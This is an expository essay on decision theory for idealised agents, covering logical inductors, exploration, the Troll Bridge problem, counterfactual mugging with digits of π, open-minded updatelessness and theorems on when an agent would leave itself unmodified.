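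### A false belief that costs nothing

With such a market, the obvious design is to take the action a with the highest E[U | A = a], the expected payoff given that the agent takes a. This is the evidentialist's rule, and it fails as before when the action has probability zero. It is also unreliable when the action's price is tiny but positive. Suppose that "the agent takes the $10" has a price of one billionth and that the payoff can only be 10 or 0. The expected payoff given that the agent takes the $10 is 10 if "the agent takes the $10 and gets 0" has a price of zero, and 0 if that sentence has a price of one billionth. An error of one billionth, far too small to notice in an ordinary price, therefore reverses the decision.

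*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a market where such an error lasts forever. Every day the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.

1. The trader bets that if the agent takes the $5, the payoff will be 5, and that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff will be 0.
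2. The other traders are too poor to move the prices back, so the agent expects 5 from the $5 and 0 from the $10.
3. The agent takes the $5.
4. The trader was right about the $5. Its bet about the $10 depended on something that didn't happen, so it gets its stake back.
5. The trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day.

Conditional bets of this sort need no special rules, because a trader can build them from ordinary contracts. Let c be the probability of a payoff of 0 given that the agent takes the $10. The trader buys one contract on "the agent takes the $10 and gets 0" and sells c contracts on "the agent takes the $10". At current prices, the sale brings in exactly what the purchase costs. If the agent takes the $5, neither contract pays anything.

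A trader that bets that the $10 would yield 10 gets its money back too. No trader can profit by correcting the false price, so the market still qualifies as a logical inductor. The agent's belief about the $10 does the same harm as a spurious proof, even without a proof.

In the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles*, a reader noted that proof can protect this particular agent. Its payoff is the bill it takes, so "if A = 10 then U = 10" has a short proof. If the market respects elementary logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved, the rich trader can't push the expected payoff of the $10 below 10. But the agent needed a market for actions whose consequences it can't prove, and the trader can still mislead it about those. Another reader asked whether one rich and misguided trader is a realistic worry. The reply was that the behaviour of these markets is hard to work out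 precisely, so people study the worst case. That seems fair for a design that is supposed to be reliable, but it doesn't show how often a typical market would go wrong.

### Random exploration

The standard fix is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an action at random. Suppose it does this on 2% of days, choosing each bill half the time. It then takes the $10 on at least 1% of days, whatever it believes. On those days the trader's bet is settled and the trader loses money. Eventually the price becomes accurate, and the agent takes the $10 on about 99% of days.

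Exploration can be dangerous because an agent that always has some ruinous option will take it about once in every hundred decisions. *Two Major Obstacles* considers it a more serious problem that the agent can now take the same action either because it expects the best result from it or because it is exploring. A predictor may be able to foresee the action in the first case but not in the second.

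Suppose the agent's payoff is the value of the bill it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent. The market can learn the agent's habits but can't predict when it will explore.

| The agent's habit | Market's probability of the $5 | Payoff from the $5 | Payoff from the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
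| Usually takes the $5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Usually takes the $10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent finds when it explores that taking the $10 pays 5 more. So it settles on the $10 and earns 11 on most days, although a habit of taking the $5 would have earned it 104. Slepnev had found the same fault in the earlier proposal to replace the agent's program at random, where the random choices were also unconnected to the forecast.

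In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration turns a cooperative agent into one that defects. Suppose the opponent tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. While both cooperate, the agent gets 2 per round. When it defects at random to explore, the opponent fails to predict this and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns that defecting earns more. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection, and both end up with 1. The agent never connects its loss with its own behaviour, because in any single round the opponent's prediction is the same whichever move the agent makes at random.

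A predictor who could foresee the agent's random choices would solve this problem, because her forecast would match the agent's act even when it explores. Exploration therefore gives the right answer only if the predictor knows more about the agent's next move than the agent does.

### The Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem, devised by Sam Eisenstat, in which neither exploration nor the chicken rule protects an agent that reasons logically. A traveller wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the traveller crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and wading through the stream instead 0.

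In the version for agents that act on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This is the world from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* with different payoffs. The agent stays off the bridge because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to do better. If it is 99% sure that its logic is sound, crossing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

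Let P be the agent's probabilities, and suppose that it gives probability zero to anything its system can refute. The programs are:

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0:     cross
    if P(wade) = 0:      wade
    if E[U | cross] > E[U | wade]:  cross
    else:                           wade

U():
    if A() = wade:                            return 0
    if A() = cross because P(cross) = 0:      return −10
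    else:                                     return 10
```

The first two lines of A() restate the chicken rule for probabilities and ensure that the agent never divides by zero. Let C be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

1. Suppose that C has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. It crosses either because P(cross) = 0 or because it expects more from crossing than from wading.
3. The agent is certain of whatever its system proves, so it expects −10 from crossing. It expects 0 from wading, so it can't be crossing for the higher expected payoff.
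4. P(cross) must then be 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
5. So if C has a proof, C is true. The system can go through steps 1 to 4 itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.
6. The agent is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it wades.

If the system is sound, the bridge was safe. P(cross) is not 0, so if the agent had crossed because it expected more from crossing, the troll would have let it pass.

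The size of the loss makes no difference. If being blown up meant losing only 0.000001, step 3 would still work, because the agent would still expect slightly less from crossing than from wading, and so would give up 10 to avoid losing a millionth. The direction of the tie-break doesn't matter much either. If the agent crosses when the two options look equal, the argument still works as long as the troll counts a tie as another dumb reason. The agent also doesn't have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

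*Troll Bridge* treats random exploration as related to the chicken rule. The rule "cross if P(cross) = 0" can be relaxed to "cross if P(cross) is below some small ε", and then replaced with "cross at random with probability ε". So in the version for an agent that explores, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. The agent reasons that if C had a proof, it would cross only by exploring or because P(cross) = 0, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. By Löb's theorem, the agent again proves C.

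*Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument above and never deliberately crosses again. An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs can avoid this. If it starts out confident enough to cross, it gets 10 every time and keeps crossing.

### Is the refusal a mistake?

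One reader thought that the agent's reasoning looked sane when put plainly. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent had better not cross. The post's author largely accepted this defense of the agent that demands proofs. The defense doesn't help the agent that uses probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk without proving anything about its own consistency.

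The post compares the problem to the smoking lesion. A hidden defect, here faulty logic, would both make the agent cross and bring disaster, so the agent avoids crossing as if that could cure the defect. Another reader drew the natural conclusion that the inference is correct for an onlooker but not for the agent. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding and should consider only what crossing would cause.

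The author illustrated the mistake with chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. When questioned, he conceded that this reasoning can be sensible. If a player's skill varies from day to day, finding a risky move appealing may be a sign that today is a bad day. But he maintained that the inference is wrong when the only reason to call the move dumb is that making it would show the player to be dumb. The agent on the bridge seems to be in that position, since its only evidence against crossing is a proof that works because the agent would accept it.

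Some supporters of proof-based choice deny that anything has gone wrong. They argue that the agent can sensibly think of its action as controlling whether arithmetic is consistent, because arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent did what its code provably rules out. This argument is hard to distinguish from using the material conditional, under which a false supposition implies everything. It is also weaker for the version with probabilities, where the troll's rule doesn't mention the consistency of arithmetic.

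The problem may also be unfair. A reader showed that if "dumb" means crossing when there is a proof that crossing ends badly, then essentially any agent fails, however it reasons about what would happen. The author replied that the troll should punish only reasoning that supporters of the theory being tested would consider bad. The version with probabilities meets this standard fairly well, because nobody thinks being certain one won't cross is a good reason to cross.

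If the refusal is a mistake, the designer still needs the chicken rule or something like it to prevent ordinary spurious beliefs, which are much more common than trolls. But an agent that reasons about its own rule can then talk itself out of a safe crossing. One reader said he would remind himself that he is a fairly reasonable person, cross, and stop thinking about it. That works, but for the same reason that deciding early works against a predictor who can't follow a long calculation.

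### A digit of π as the coin

In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin toss. If the digit is even, she asks for $100. If it is odd, she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100. We assume she picked the position without knowing the digit, since otherwise she could always pick an even one. The agent calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and hears her request.

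An agent that updates on mathematics refuses, since it knows that the digit is even. Suppose that an updateless agent goes back to a time when it gave the digit a probability p of being odd. A policy of paying is then worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than 1/101. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit will put p at about ½, so the agent pays.

The case for paying is the same as with an ordinary coin, but the world in which the agent collects the money is much stranger. Dai's program for the original problem took the coin as an input, so it had two runs, one for each side of the coin, and the agent could add them up. A program for the new problem has no such input:

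```
U():
    if the trillionth digit of π is even:
        if A("even") = pay:             return −100     else:  return 0
    else:
        if Predict(A, "even") = pay:    return 10,000   else:  return 0
```

The last line could never have run, so an agent that pays must give weight to a history of U() that contradicts arithmetic. If it tried to fill in that history, it would have to ask whether every method of calculating π gives the other digit there, and what happens to the theorems that imply otherwise. From this contradiction, by the principle of explosion, it could also prove that the predictor pays nobody.

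In practice the agent can use its earlier beliefs without answering the question. It gave the odd digit a probability of ½ because it hadn't yet found the contradiction, and it used that probability without specifying anything else about the world where the digit is odd. Perhaps the object of its concern is better described as a possibility it once couldn't rule out than as a world.

*Two Major Obstacles* turns this into a repeated problem where the agent has every opportunity to learn. Each day there is a new random bit b, which the agent knows and the predictor won't learn for a very long time. In every other respect she is far more powerful, and she can work out what the agent would do on either value of b. The agent takes $5 or $10. When b = 1, it also receives a large reward if she predicts that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. With a reward of 100, the best policy is to take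 the $5 when b = 0 and the $10 when b = 1, which earns

½ × 5 + ½ × (10 + 100) = 57.5

on average. Always taking the $10 earns 10. But when b = 0, the agent knows that it won't receive the reward, and the $10 pays 5 more. When b = 1, nothing it does now changes what it would have done with the other bit, and the $10 pays 5 more again. The agent converges on always taking the $10, and exploration doesn't help.

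The post argues that such cases are common. People who decline to say whether they know a secret have to decline even when they don't know one, though this does them some social harm. Otherwise, their silence would reveal that they have something to hide. Poker players face the same problem in every hand. An agent with an ordinary prior could go back to it and choose a policy for both values of b, but a logical inductor has no such prior, only a series of daily prices that don't change according to Bayes' law.

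### How much mathematics to disregard

The simplest way to make a logical inductor updateless is to have it choose its policy using its prices from some early day. As with the small budget in Drescher's problem, that day can be too late, when the agent already knows the digit, or too early. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's starting beliefs "terrible", because it hasn't yet had time to think.

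Suppose the agent chooses its policy using its beliefs from an early day, when it gave probability ½ to every sentence it hadn't examined. A predictor tells it that 97 is prime, so it owes her $100, and that she would have paid it $10,000 if 97 had been composite. By the calculation above, the agent pays. She returns with 101, then 103, and takes another $100 for each prime she can name. The agent could protect itself by suspecting that she picks only numbers she knows to be prime, but then its beliefs on that early day must already include a sensible view of people who make such offers. They must also include enough arithmetic to compare policies.

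Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to argue that no fixed day is right. The coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. The predictor first shows the agent several practice tosses. She then makes the toss that counts, asks for $10 if it lands heads, and gives $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid. What the agent should do depends on which agents she considers in the second case:

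- If she asks what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. Paying is better if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- If she considers every set of practice tosses that the agent might have seen, and pays with the total probability that it would have handed over the money, the agent should pay whatever it saw.

A short calculation confirms the second verdict. Let h be the probability of heads after a particular set of tosses. Adding "pay after these tosses" to the policy costs 10h on average and gains 100 × ½ = 50, with both amounts multiplied by the probability of seeing those tosses. Since 10h is at most 10, paying is always better.

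In the first case, the best policy uses the practice tosses just as an updating agent would. The agent should therefore ignore information when a predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done without it, and use it otherwise. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat mathematics the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm once the agent has learned better. But to do this, the agent must know which facts the predictors around it have taken into account, and it needs a source for that knowledge too.

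Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* concludes that the conflict between learning and commitment has no general solution. In the discussion, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said he was asking which actions the earlier self should allow to depend on which later discoveries. If an action depends on more information, the agent can respond better to what it finds, but others may exploit that dependence, as the human did in the number game by writing 9. Since agents with different priors will make this tradeoff differently, Soto expects that they may adopt incompatible policies and do badly against each other.

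He didn't think greater intelligence would necessarily solve this. Improving a Go program makes it better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself, and bargaining between equals may be more like playing a copy. Yudkowsky's point shows that UDT doesn't require ignorance, but it leaves open which prior the agent should start from.

A commenter proposed that the agent choose its policy without updating on its observations, but use every theorem it has proved. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still handles Newcomb's problem and the ordinary coin. It refuses to pay when a digit of π replaces the coin, which the commenter accepted as a small loss because he didn't expect to meet such cases often. Soto doubted that one can always separate mathematical from empirical knowledge, and thought other agents might gain an advantage by committing before they calculate.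 The commenter saw no difficulty in the distinction for an agent with a definite prior and a definite channel for its observations.

The commenter seems right about that for an artificial agent. But an agent that followed his proposal would lose more than he suggests, because it would also give up the million in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem.

Dai has mostly stopped working on decision theory. Looking back, he listed the questions he had been trying to answer. They include how to define "if" for logical facts so that the resulting decisions are reasonable, and how humans, who don't know their own source code, should reason about the correlation between their choices and other people's. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive answer to any of them. He now thinks UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than people had supposed.

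### Revising the starting point

Some writers want to keep the policy of an updateless agent but let it correct its prior. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, begins with a predictor who repeatedly mugs the agent over the same coin toss. According to a fixed prior, the agent should pay every time. If the prior was wrong about the coin or the predictor, the agent keeps paying because of that mistake. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited May 2026) describes the aim as letting the probabilities change somewhat without fully updating on the evidence.

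Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, work out a version for an agent that discovers a possibility it had never thought of. Their example is a game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve first. Alice sees what the other driver does before she acts, but the other driver can predict her policy. A normal driver swerves if Alice's policy is to dare regardless, and dares if her policy is to swerve when dared. A crazy driver always dares. Alice's payoffs are as follows:

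| Alice's policy when the other driver dares | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If c is the prior probability that the driver is crazy, daring is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should dare when c is below 1/10.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might be crazy. She adopts the policy of daring, and the other driver also dares, which was impossible in her model. She then thinks of crazy drivers. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her policy and may crash. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If the answer is ½, daring was worth −5, and she swerves.

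Alice treats the other driver's daring as a reminder of a possibility she had overlooked, not as evidence that the possibility is true, so she isn't updating on it. If she decides that c should have been 5%, daring was worth −0.5, and she still dares even though the other driver already has.

A normal driver can also exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that his daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant in which she revises her policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. In that variant she keeps daring, and she crashes if the driver is crazy. They show that no rule can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer the rule that is best by the revised prior. Their preference is reasonable if Alice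 trusts her revised prior, because the safe rule does worse by that prior.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* appealed to the principle that an agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Alice cannot apply that principle to crazy drivers, because she had no probability for them before she thought of them.

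Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose the prior the agent should have had, and they don't extend the proposal to mathematics. An agent that has just proved that 97 is prime could say that it should have known this from the start, and stop paying the predictor. But it could say the same about the trillionth digit of π, and refuse to pay then too. Open-mindedness helps with mathematics only if the agent can tell a bad starting belief from a reasonable probability of ½.

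### When an agent would leave itself unchanged

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Dai asked whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would not, since it would rather be an agent that takes one box. UDT ought to do better, because it already selects the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this and found no earlier published theorem on the subject.

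In this setup, some actions can modify the agent by forcing it to respond in a fixed way to particular observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to apply a soldering iron to its own circuits. Any policy that includes modifications therefore has an equivalent policy without them, which uses the counterparts and gives the responses that the modifications would have forced.

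For UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the theorem needs the assumption that policies leading to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so self-modification matters only through its effect on behaviour. Any policy that includes modifications then has the same expected utility as its equivalent without them, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued that a useful theorem must cover agents that can't predict exactly what they will do later. UDT1, which chooses one response at a time, is closer to such an agent, but it has the coordination problem Dai found in 2010. An agent that asks for $10 whichever way a coin lands, when it could have had $20, would choose to rewrite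 itself as UDT1.1.

The main theorem states that UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself under five assumptions:

- *Limited modification.* Each modification changes the response to one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- *Fairness.* A modification is worth as much as its lookalike, on the supposition that the agent was going to give the forced response anyway.
- *Faith in maximisation.* When the agent supposes that it will make the best choice at the other observation, it expects a result at least as good as if it knew which choice that was.
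- *Coordination.* The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination of responses.
- *Self-knowledge.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it need not know which actions this leads to.

Suppose that the agent observes o and considers a modification that would force the response r to another observation, o′.

1. By fairness, the modification is worth as much as its lookalike together with r.
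2. This can't exceed the value of the best combination of a response to o′ and an action at o that modifies nothing.
3. By faith in maximisation, the agent can get at least that value by choosing well at o, on the supposition that its response to o′ will be the one in the best combination, whatever that is.
4. By coordination, the response in the best combination is the one that UDT1 would choose at o′.
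5. By self-knowledge, the agent is already certain that it will choose that response, so the supposition in step 3 adds nothing. Some action that modifies nothing is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

The agent thus trusts its later decisions because it knows how it will make them, which is the kind of trust Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. But this result depends heavily on its assumptions. Coordination excludes the agent that settles for $10. Demski and colleagues admit that faith in maximisation is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. The proof also requires the agent to have exact expectations about its own expectations.

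The theorem assumes a prior, so it doesn't yet cover an agent that is still learning mathematics. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a version of it will hold for logical inductors under some extra conditions. One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change when it thinks, even if it sees nothing new, so a policy has to map complete states of belief to actions. But a sentence that lists all of the inductor's prices on a given day is much longer than any sentence it has priced by then.

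In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed rules for pricing these long sentences, so that the agent can treat each day's new prices as an observation and update on them by Bayes' law. If Q stands for a possible list of tomorrow's prices, then today's price of a sentence S must be the average of the prices that S might have tomorrow:

P(S) = Σ_Q P(tomorrow's prices are Q) · Q(S)

An agent can satisfy this equation by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Whenever a price changes, the agent has to update on an event it had assigned probability zero.
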